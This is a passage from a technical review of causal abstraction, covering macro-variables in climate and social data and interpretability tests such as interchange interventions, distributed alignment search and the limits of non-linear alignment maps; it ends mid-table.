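1. A neural network learns to predict the average temperature map that goes with each wind map.
2. A clustering program groups wind maps with similar predictions.
3. For each temperature map, the algorithm measures how close its nearest neighbours are among the maps that occurred with each group of winds. Close neighbours mean that such a map is common with those winds.
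4. The clustering program groups temperature maps that are common with the same winds.

They asked for four wind states and four temperature states, and chose the names after looking at the groups. "Cold" and "Warm" refer to the waters off the American coast. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the four temperature states for one wind state.

| Wind, compared with the average | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
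|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| More easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| More easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Chalupka and colleagues checked the names "El Niño" and "La Niña" against the standard definition, which is based on the temperature of one region of the Pacific. About 75% of the maps in the "El Niño" group showed that region more than 0.5°C above normal, and about 85% of those in the "La Niña" group showed it more than 0.5°C below. The match is good but imperfect, as one would expect from an approximate macro-variable.

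The algorithm could separate El Niño and La Niña from other patterns with any number of groups from four to 16, but not with two or three. Groups beyond the fourth mostly divided the two states more finely. When Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the maps in time, which removes any connection between wind and temperature, all four wind groups gave nearly the same temperature probabilities, and no group matched El Niño or La Niña. A standard clustering program that grouped maps by their appearance did worse than causal feature learning, even with 16 groups. So in these data El Niño differs from other patterns in its relation to the wind and not just in how the map looks.

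That relation may still not be the effect of wind on temperature. Winds change the temperature of the sea, but the temperature also changes air pressure and therefore the wind, so warm water may have caused some of the westerly winds in the table. Wind and temperature may also have unmeasured common causes. The study compared wind and temperature from the same week, so timing could not separate these possibilities. If someone imposed westerly winds on the Pacific, El Niño might follow more or less often than the 1/4 in the table.

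Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the Causal Coarsening Theorem, which lets researchers start from observational groups, still requires some experiments and does not cover feedback. Yet they write that two wind maps in the same group are guaranteed to have the same effect on temperature. That guarantee comes from the theorem, so it does not hold for a system with feedback. They suggest running the missing experiments in a detailed climate model, where a researcher can change the wind and see whether El Niño becomes more likely. These experiments would also reveal the macro-model's worst-case error, which researchers cannot learn from observations.

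### Job training, newspapers and redlining

Huang and colleagues (2025) applied causal feature learning to three sets of social data, two of which came from randomized experiments.

The first experiment randomly assigned people to a job training program and measured the change in their income. The algorithm grouped participants by age, education and whether they had received the training. When it formed two groups, one contained mostly younger, trained people and the other mostly older, untrained people. Many untrained people under 20 were in the same group as trained people, which suggests that training made little difference at that age.

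Huang and colleagues checked this with an ordinary regression. For participants of up to average age, the estimated effect of training was a loss of about $410, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For older participants, it was a gain of about $2,480, and the difference of about $2,890 between the groups was statistically significant. This supports the grouping, but the regression used the same data that had suggested the grouping, so a new sample would be a better test.

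The finer groupings were less stable. With four groups, one consisted entirely of untrained people. Huang and colleagues then divided income changes into intervals, as their version of the theory requires, and repeated the analysis with 13 different numbers of intervals. The untrained group reappeared in only two cases, with 218 and 435 intervals. They attribute this inconsistency to randomness in the algorithm and say the group is more likely to appear with more intervals. Two cases are weak evidence for that, and it seems safer to trust only the two-group result.

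These groups are also not quite macro-variables that anyone could set. The experimenters randomly assigned the training but not anyone's age. The grouping is useful for showing whom the training worked for, but not what would happen if a person's age or education changed.

The second experiment gave 3,347 people a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, one to the conservative *Washington Times*, or no subscription, and then measured their political views. Huang and colleagues used the algorithm to compress the participants' background information, such as age, voting history and party preference, into between 3 and 12 groups. They report that each newspaper moved its readers in its own political direction, whereas the original study found a liberal shift from both. The estimates do not support much of a conclusion, because the effect of the *Post* was liberal in every version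 but not statistically significant, and the effect of the *Times* was close to zero and changed sign with six groups.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that this kind of compression is safe even without randomization. If the background information is enough to remove confounding, they argue, then so are the groups. The proof has a gap. The algorithm groups people who have the same overall distribution of outcomes, but people can have the same overall distribution for different reasons. Suppose there are equally many people of two kinds:

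| Kind of person | Recovery rate if untreated | Recovery rate if treated | Share who get treated | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.5 |

Treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.4 for both kinds of person. Because both have an overall recovery rate of 0.5, the algorithm puts them in one group. Within that group, 65% of treated people and 35% of untreated people recover, so treatment seems to raise the rate by only 0.3. This happens because the kind of person who is less likely to recover, with or without treatment, is treated more often. Random assignment prevents this problem in the newspaper experiment.

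The third data set was observational. It combined census data with a score for redlining, based on old maps that graded neighbourhoods by mortgage risk. Of 11,348 census tracts, 487 had a higher score in 2020 than in 2010. Huang and colleagues matched each of these with a similar tract whose score had not risen. The estimated effects on poverty and house prices were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the algorithm did not separate the two kinds of tract. That agreement is reassuring, but matching can only balance measured characteristics, and Huang and colleagues say that the method needs randomized treatment to detect differences in effects.

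Data like these never give exactly equal probabilities, so the groups can only be approximately right. One option is to require every member of a group to have an effect close to the group's average, which limits the worst case. Huang and colleagues use a theorem from graph theory to prove a weaker guarantee. If there are enough states and their effects are spread evenly enough, the states can always be grouped so that, in most groups, any sufficiently large part has nearly the same average effects as the whole group. A single state in a large group can still behave quite differently, so the theorem does not rule out an ambiguous manipulation. Their experiments used ordinary clustering instead of this construction.

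### Learning a macro-model without experiments

When experiments are impossible, researchers have to replace them with assumptions. Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim work out which ones in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024). They first show that a coarse model that reproduces the observations perfectly will still almost never be right about interventions unless something else constrains it.

Their example is a drug that patients take in two doses. The coarse model's only variables are whether a patient took both doses and whether the patient recovered. Of those who took both, 85% recovered. But wealthy patients were more likely to take both doses, and the drug works only for them. If everyone took both doses, 50% would recover. Two coarse models can fit the observations equally well but predict 95% and 29% for this recovery rate, so one makes the drug look excellent and the other harmful.

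The problem disappears if the coarse model also includes wealth. A researcher can then compare patients of equal wealth and average the results, which gives the correct 50%. To know that this is enough, the researcher needs the cluster graph, including any links for hidden common causes. This graph requires much less knowledge than a graph of all the detailed variables, especially when those are the pixels of an image, but the researcher cannot get it from the data.

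The algorithm takes the graph and trains two neural networks, both consistent with it, to reproduce the coarse observations. One network is trained to make the effect in question as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. If the two effects are equal, the graph and the data determine the answer. Otherwise, the algorithm reports failure. Xia and Bareinboim prove that this procedure is correct whenever the grouping is valid and the training succeeds.

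The test used simulated data about restaurant meals and body weight. The detailed variables included the restaurant, the dish, and the carbohydrates, fat and protein in each dish. The coarse variables recorded only whether the dish was unhealthy, whether it was high in calories and whether the customer was overweight. With the coarse variables, the two networks' estimates soon converged and were more accurate than with the detailed variables, for which the gap between the largest and smallest effect did not close.

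This shows how much a good grouping helps, but the researchers had supplied the grouping. It has to meet what they call the abstract invariance condition, which requires values in the same group to have the same effects at the coarse level. Grouping by calories may not meet it. Twenty grams of protein and twenty grams of carbohydrate both contain 80 calories, but if only protein affected body weight, setting the calories would be an ambiguous manipulation.

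Xia and Bareinboim prove that without further information about the mechanism, the only grouping certain to meet the condition is the one that keeps every value separate. Their method for learning a representation therefore re-expresses the variables in a form that is easier to work with, without making them coarser, and the originals can be recovered from it. If a researcher knows that some differences do not matter, such as the rotation of an image, the method can use that knowledge to merge values.

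One test of this method used images of handwritten digits in which color and digit were strongly associated. Most zeros, for example, were red. Setting the digit to zero without touching the color should produce zeros of all colors. An ordinary image generator produced mostly red ones because it had learned the association, while the new method produced zeros in a range of colors. The new method could also show what a particular five would have looked like as a zero, and it usually kept the five's color.

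Xia and Bareinboim's approach can therefore work without the experiments that causal feature learning needs, but only if someone provides the causal graph and either a valid grouping or the knowledge to find one.

### Working with a lossy grouping

Compressing data usually discards something that matters, so the invariance condition will often fail. Xia and Bareinboim drop this condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025). A macro-intervention then stands for a probability distribution over several micro-interventions instead of a single one. This is an intervention distribution in Beckers and colleagues' sense, except that it can vary with the circumstances.

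In the paper's example, two insurance companies sell three plans, and a data scientist groups the two cheap ones together. Insurers approve 90% of claims under one cheap plan and 10% under the other. The first company gives 80% of its cheap-plan customers the plan with the 90% approval rate, while the second gives it to 20%.

Xia and Bareinboim weight each plan by how often it would occur in the given circumstances. Setting the plan to "cheap" therefore gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. Hoel's equal weights would give 0.5 for both.

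This calculation avoids the spurious effects that Tsao and colleagues warned about because it uses the natural mix only to weight the plans, and each plan's approval rate comes from interventions. If neither plan affected approval, the calculation would give the same rate for both.

Discarding this information also changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan. In the coarse model, the company still helps predict approval once we know that the plan is cheap, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The coarse graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and links for hidden common causes, and prove that the resulting graph contains exactly the constraints a researcher needs. They also report that the method works on high-dimensional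 images. But readers might misread the new arrow as meaning that one company treats the same claim more generously than the other.

With these weights, the coarse model matches the detailed one on every question that can be asked in coarse terms, as long as people carry out "cheap" in the usual proportions. It is less reliable when those proportions change. Suppose a regulator requires the first company to sell only cheap plans, and the company responds by offering everyone the bad one. The approval rate is then 0.10 instead of the predicted 0.74, an error of 0.64. The equal-weight average would have predicted 0.5, an error of 0.4. The natural mix therefore predicts better when the usual proportions hold, but its worst-case error is larger when somebody can choose the plan.

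## How is causal abstraction used to test what a neural network computes?

A trained neural network is a causal system that turns an input into an output through successive layers of numbers called activations. It computes each layer from the ones before it. Researchers can read every activation, set any of them to any value and let the rest of the computation run. Unlike with the winds and temperatures of the Pacific, no hidden common cause can interfere. But a list of billions of numbers explains very little. Mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior.

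Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a proposed algorithm explains what a network computes. The network is the low-level model, and its activations are the micro-variables. The algorithm is the high-level model, and its intermediate results are the macro-variables. The algorithm passes if intervening on the network always has the same effect on the output as the matching intervention on the algorithm.

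### An interchange intervention

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might first compute S = x + y and then add z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and that a particular part of its activations holds S.

To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations in that part. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the part now holds S = 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds z = 3 and outputs 12. This is called an interchange intervention, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input.

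Neither input gives 12 on its own, and other hypotheses about the part predict other outputs:

| What the part contributes to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

The swap cannot distinguish a part that holds the sum of x and y from one that still holds x and y separately, because swapping either part gives 12.

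A researcher can do this experiment without knowing how the network represents a 9, because the swap copies whatever activations were there. *PLOT* (2026) makes explicit that such a test specifies an intervention but not a map from activations to the values of S.

If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network agrees with the algorithm on every pair, and also when we swap the part that holds z, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Lorenz and Tull treat interchange interventions as a special case that sets variables only to values the model produces. The swapped values are therefore realistic, but the test doesn't show what the network would do if its activations were set to arbitrary numbers.

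A more common method is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from the network's activations. But a probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use to compute its output. Suppose a network has three hidden units, which hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies the second. A probe can predict x + y from the first unit with perfect accuracy. Yet replacing that unit's value with 9, its value on the input (4, 5, 6), doesn't change the output, because nothing downstream uses the unit.

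### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely agree with a simple algorithm every time, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs tried)

In this test, the network and the algorithm both run on the base input, with the matching parts set to their values from the source input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets a perfect score for every variable as agreement under all possible interventions. That interpretation requires trying all of them, which is impossible for a network that reads text. Even in the three-digit example, which has only a million pairs, testing 1,000 random pairs without a failure still leaves room, at the 95% confidence level, for a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or about 3,000 pairs.

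A score below 100% is harder to interpret because it is an average. Suppose the adding network fails exactly when the source has x = 9. Its IIA is 90%, the same as that of a network that fails on a random tenth of pairs, even though the algorithm describes the first network perfectly for nine tenths of the sources. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes searching for sets of inputs on which the algorithm always holds. Under the worst-case error of Beckers and colleagues, both networks would get the worst possible score, since one wrong output is enough.

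IIA also uses only the algorithm's output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. If that output is only "yes" or "no", the network and the algorithm will often agree by chance. Many swaps should also leave such an answer unchanged, and a network unaffected by those swaps would score perfectly on them.

### The first test on language

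Geiger and two colleagues introduced interchange interventions in 2020, and the 2021 paper connected them to the theory of causal abstraction. Its main experiment used pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A tree-shaped algorithm solves it by comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases, then the whole sentences.

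Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on these pairs. BERT was a language model already trained on large amounts of text, while the BiLSTM, a smaller network of an older type, started from scratch. Both learned the training examples almost perfectly, but on new examples BERT was right 88.5% of the time and the BiLSTM 46.3%. They hypothesized that BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

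They tested 14 intermediate results of the algorithm one at a time, such as the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, and looked for each in 11 of BERT's layers. Each search used 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs. They reported the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members gave the predicted answer, rather than reporting an average.

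For almost every intermediate result, this set contained a substantial share of the 1,000 examples for BERT and a much smaller share for the BiLSTM. The best match for the relation between the object phrases was in the fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. Probes found information about the same relation almost everywhere, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few places.

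There is good evidence that BERT computes some of these relations, but weaker evidence that it follows the whole tree. The researchers tested each intermediate result separately, and a set counted even if the answer should have changed for only one of its pairs. The training data also included labeled pairs of phrases, so BERT had been trained to compute the relations the researchers then looked for. Without those pairs, its accuracy fell to 54.5%.

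### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 method assumes that each variable has its own group of activations. Networks often spread several variables over the same activations, and then no group passes the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

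h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source be p = 1, q = 1. If we give the algorithm the source's value of p, it has two true inputs and outputs "true". If we give the network the source's value of h₁, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". The outputs differ because h₁ is a mixture of p and q.

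Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate numbers. We can then swap only p, rotate forward again and run the rest of the network. The sum is now about 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a place in the network and decides how many dimensions to allow for each variable of the algorithm. The rotation starts out random.
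2. The network processes a base and a source, and the rotation re-expresses both sets of activations.
3. The dimensions reserved for the variable take their values from the source. The rest keep their values from the base.
4. The inverse rotation turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the network computes an output.
5. The algorithm undergoes the matching swap. Its output is the target, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's output more like it.

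Steps 2 to 5 repeat over many pairs. Only the rotation changes, and it serves as the alignment map between the network and the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining dimensions as a place for activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects and outputs "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are "true", and (A, B, C, C) is "false". The natural algorithm computes two intermediate results, whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal. DAS found an alignment for this algorithm in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, where guessing would give about 0.50. An alternative algorithm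 that stores the identity of the first object reached only 0.52 in that layer.

The second test used BERT and pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the answer if the sentence contains a negation. DAS again reached 1.00. (The paper prints the same numbers for the search over groups of neurons as in the first test, presumably by mistake.)

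Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the dimensions that DAS had found, to test whether these could be split into the separate items being compared. This failed for the objects, with an IIA of 0.51, so the network had stored the equality itself. It succeeded for the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that point BERT still stored the two words separately, and the researchers could compute the entailment relation from them. The adding network had the same ambiguity, because storing x and y separately passes the same test as storing their sum. Both original alignments had scored 1.00, so a perfect score did not settle what the network had computed.

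### Scaling up to a language model

With DAS, researchers must choose the number of dimensions for each variable by hand. If a place in the network has 1,024 activations, trying every number would take 1,024 training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number during training. Each dimension gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source to mix in, and the weights gradually move until each is 0 or 1.

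Wu and colleagues applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. They told it to say "yes" only if an item cost between two given amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. They then compared four algorithms for the task. All four would answer every question correctly, so they could not be distinguished by their answers alone.

| Intermediate result in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
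|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base input has a price of $1.00 and limits of $3.00 and $8.00, and the source input has a price of $5.00 and limits of $2.00 and $7.00. The base price is below its lower limit, but the source price is above its lower limit. When the first variable takes its value from the source, the algorithm outputs "yes" for the $1.00 price, and Alpaca usually did the same.

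The comparison with random rotations matters because a score of 0.70 looks good on its own. The two algorithms that check the limits beat their baselines by at least 0.36, and the other two by at most 0.12. All the scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best over several layers, many positions in the text and three training runs.

The alignments also generalized to new situations. One that Wu and colleagues trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 when they tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the score for the two-limit algorithm only from 0.86 to 0.83. The score was still 0.71 on questions that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests that the model checks the limits even when its final answer is wrong.

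These transfer tests are stronger evidence than the original scores, because a rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million adjustable numbers and might fit peculiarities of the training pairs. Such flexibility can produce high scores even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score would not rule out a structure, because the network might store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate.

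### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

Activation patching is a related method that also replaces activations, and it measures how much a component matters. A researcher might run a language model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", then on a corrupted version of the sentence, and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If this restores the preference for "Mary", those activations help to produce it. The researcher does not have to propose a complete algorithm. The term also covers replacing activations with zeros or noise, so an interchange intervention is a special case.

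Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, starts from a full hypothesis and makes every replacement of activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. In the adding network, the part that holds S on (1, 2, 3) could take its activations from (0, 3, 7), because x + y is 3 in both cases. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input. If the output stays at 6, the hypothesis passes the test, but if it changes to 10, the part also carries z. Unlike patching, which looks for a change in behavior, scrubbing checks that behavior stays the same. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places scrubbing between tests of a simplified explanation and measurements of a component's effect, with its position depending on which score the researcher reports.

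### Comparing ways of finding variables

By 2025 there were several methods for locating a variable in a network, but papers usually tested them on different tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark. One part of it uses mostly interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to score how well methods locate given variables in language models.

In one task, the model reads a question about an object's color and picks one of four lettered answers. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base, with the letters A to D, and second in the source, with the letters P to S. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q. A method has to separate the two variables to get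 both results right.

The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, at the best layer for each method.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 83 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 80 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 74 | 56 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65 | 72 | 55 |
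| All activations at that place | 68 | 62 | 45 |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features did no better here than single neurons, although many researchers had hoped they would correspond to meaningful concepts. DAS did best, which is unsurprising because it uses the algorithm to build its features, whereas the other methods use it only to select from existing ones. Small gaps in the first column mean little, since the public test set for that task has only 50 questions.

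The last column concerns the method children learn for adding two-digit numbers. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so we carry a 1 and get 42. If we replace that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the algorithm gives 32. No method made Llama do this reliably, and the results for Gemma-2, a smaller model, were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a variable for the carried digit, or may store it in a form that rotations cannot isolate. Both models can often add correctly, but we cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS to argue that Llama relies on ordinary base-10 addition even when it reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle.

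*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Only one team entered the part on locating variables. Its two methods improved substantially on earlier results by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps instead of rotations. *PLOT* instead narrows down the location step by step with optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. It still uses IIA to evaluate the result.

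### Tracking what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) also uses these tests, to study how a language model tracks what the characters in a story believe. In each short story, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that character did not see it being filled. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 cases per experiment that the model answered correctly before any swap.

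The proposed algorithm numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance and links the numbers that belong together. To answer a question, it works out the number of the right drink and only then looks up the drink's name. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback and compare it to a pointer in a computer program, which stores the address of a piece of data instead of the data itself.

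In the base story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. In the source story, Carla comes first and pours tea. Both runs end at the same punctuation mark, where the model is about to answer. The algorithm predicts two different effects of swapping the activations there:

- If the model has already looked up the drink, the swap brings in "tea".
- If it has only the drink's number, the swap brings in "first", and the first drink in the base story is beer.

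Swapping activations after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. Swapping them anywhere between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer". As with the 12 in the adding network, the model doesn't give "beer" for either story on its own. A model that only copied the drink's name forward would not be expected to produce it, so this is strong evidence for the numbering. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models and on a second set of stories. To locate the variables more precisely, they used a learned mask that selects directions in the activations, rather than DAS.

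In these stories the numbers track who did what, but not what anyone believes. Other stories add a sentence about whether one character can see the other. Switching the activations for that sentence from "cannot see" to "can see" changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. After layer 31, the same change worked at the question and answer instead. Between these ranges, it worked only when made in both places at once, as one would expect if the model were matching a pointer with an address. Prakash and colleagues think the model then retrieves the number of the character being watched, but say they cannot confirm this using stories with two characters. They also caution that the results are not evidence of sentience.

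### How certain is a score?

Even 80 successes in 80 cases are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%. Most papers report a single score without a margin of error. Asiaee treats the score as an estimate of an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and gives methods for calculating how far off the estimate may be.

If a researcher decides in advance to test n random pairs, a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of

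√(ln(40) / 2n)

For 1,000 pairs, the margin is 4.3 percentage points either way. The formula does not hold if a researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest version widens the margin at 1,000 pairs to 9.5 points. A more refined version is often much narrower because it accounts for how little scores near 0 or 1 vary.

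Searching many places and reporting the best one also inflates the score. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of places searched. The 2021 study of BERT had 154 combinations of variables and layers. For a search over that many places, the correction widens the margin for 1,000 pairs from 4.3 to 6.6 points.

Asiaee tested these methods on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The high-level models were smaller versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. An interchange intervention swapped each remaining unit with a set probability. Raising this probability from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the IIA from 99% to 69% for the version that kept the 256 most variable units. At a probability of 0.1, the refined method needed 64 trials to establish an IIA of at least 90%, and the simple method needed 1,141.

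The difference between 99% and 69% matters more in practice than the statistical margins. An IIA score depends on the network, the algorithm and the distribution of interventions, much as a macro-variable's error depended on how people carried out an intervention. Asiaee recommends reporting scores for several intervention distributions, from mild to severe.

The result can also depend on how outputs are compared. With the severe swaps, one comparison in Asiaee's experiments gave 67% based on matching answers and 58% based on the probabilities the models assigned to all the answers. The confidence intervals did not overlap, so more data would not have removed the difference. Asiaee says the method reliably estimates a chosen score but cannot establish that the proposed algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

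## Can a neural network pass the test without computing the proposed algorithm?

A network can pass the test without computing the proposed algorithm if there are no limits on the alignment map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses only rotations, but causal abstraction in general does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

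### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns interchange interventions and has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every answer remains reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it.
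4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one place in each layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random and their activations are exact real numbers. They ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

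The adding network from the previous section, in which one part is supposed to hold S = x + y, shows how the proof works. Suppose the alignment map turns a layer's activations into two numbers, each encoding the whole input, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes (0.123, 0.123) and (4, 5, 6) becomes (0.456, 0.456). This is possible because different inputs produce different activations.

Now we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the first number of its pair with the first number of the pair for (4, 5, 6). The result is (0.456, 0.123). Because no input produces this pair, we can freely choose which ordinary activations the map turns it back into. The hypothesis predicts the output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations right next to those for (4, 5, 3), from which the network outputs 12.

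We could support a rival hypothesis just as easily. If the first number is supposed to hold only x, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so we send the same pair to a point next to the activations for (4, 2, 3). With 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 mixed pairs, and we can choose a point for each one separately. The alignment map is then a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an output.

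The second assumption gives the map access to the whole input, and the third lets it produce any answer. But the main reason a network can pass the test without computing the algorithm is that the map can treat every mixed pair separately. A rotation lacks this freedom because the same few angles determine where all the pairs go. Unrestricted encoders could inflate effective information in a similar way, by assigning one value to every micro-state.

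### High scores with random weights

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as a non-linear alignment map and compared it with rotations. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on examples they had not used for training.

They first used a task from the original DAS experiments, comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA of the algorithm that computes the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in those experiments. With the non-linear map it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so where the variables seemed to be depended on the choice of map. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%.

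The one exception was an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the non-linear map reached over 99% on those 1,000. They conclude that the map was probably too small to hold the full lookup table.

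The second task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four language models from the Pythia family, which comes in many sizes with copies saved throughout training.

| Model size (parameters) | Learns the task? | Non-linear map, random weights | Non-linear map, after training |
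|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million | no | 100% | lower |
| 70 million | no | 100% | lower |
| 160 million | yes | 100% | close to 100% |
| 410 million | yes | 100% | close to 100% |

The two smallest models never learn the task, yet the map could still match the algorithm to them, and more easily before training than after. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

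These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The theorem requires this assumption for runs without an intervention, where the alignment map has no effect. IIA counts only runs with an intervention, so it can be perfect for a network that gets the task wrong when there is no intervention.

The largest model started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. In copies of the model saved during training, a non-linear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every point, including the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only for the fully trained model. So training made the variable easier to find, but the eight-layer map's IIA did not reflect this.

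### Telling two algorithms apart

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used. The input was six objects in three pairs, and the answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. Two algorithms always get this right:

- "And-Or-And" checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "true" if either check succeeds.
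- "And-Or" checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, then answers "true" if both checks succeed.

The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's results there. They then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

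| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | 1.00 |
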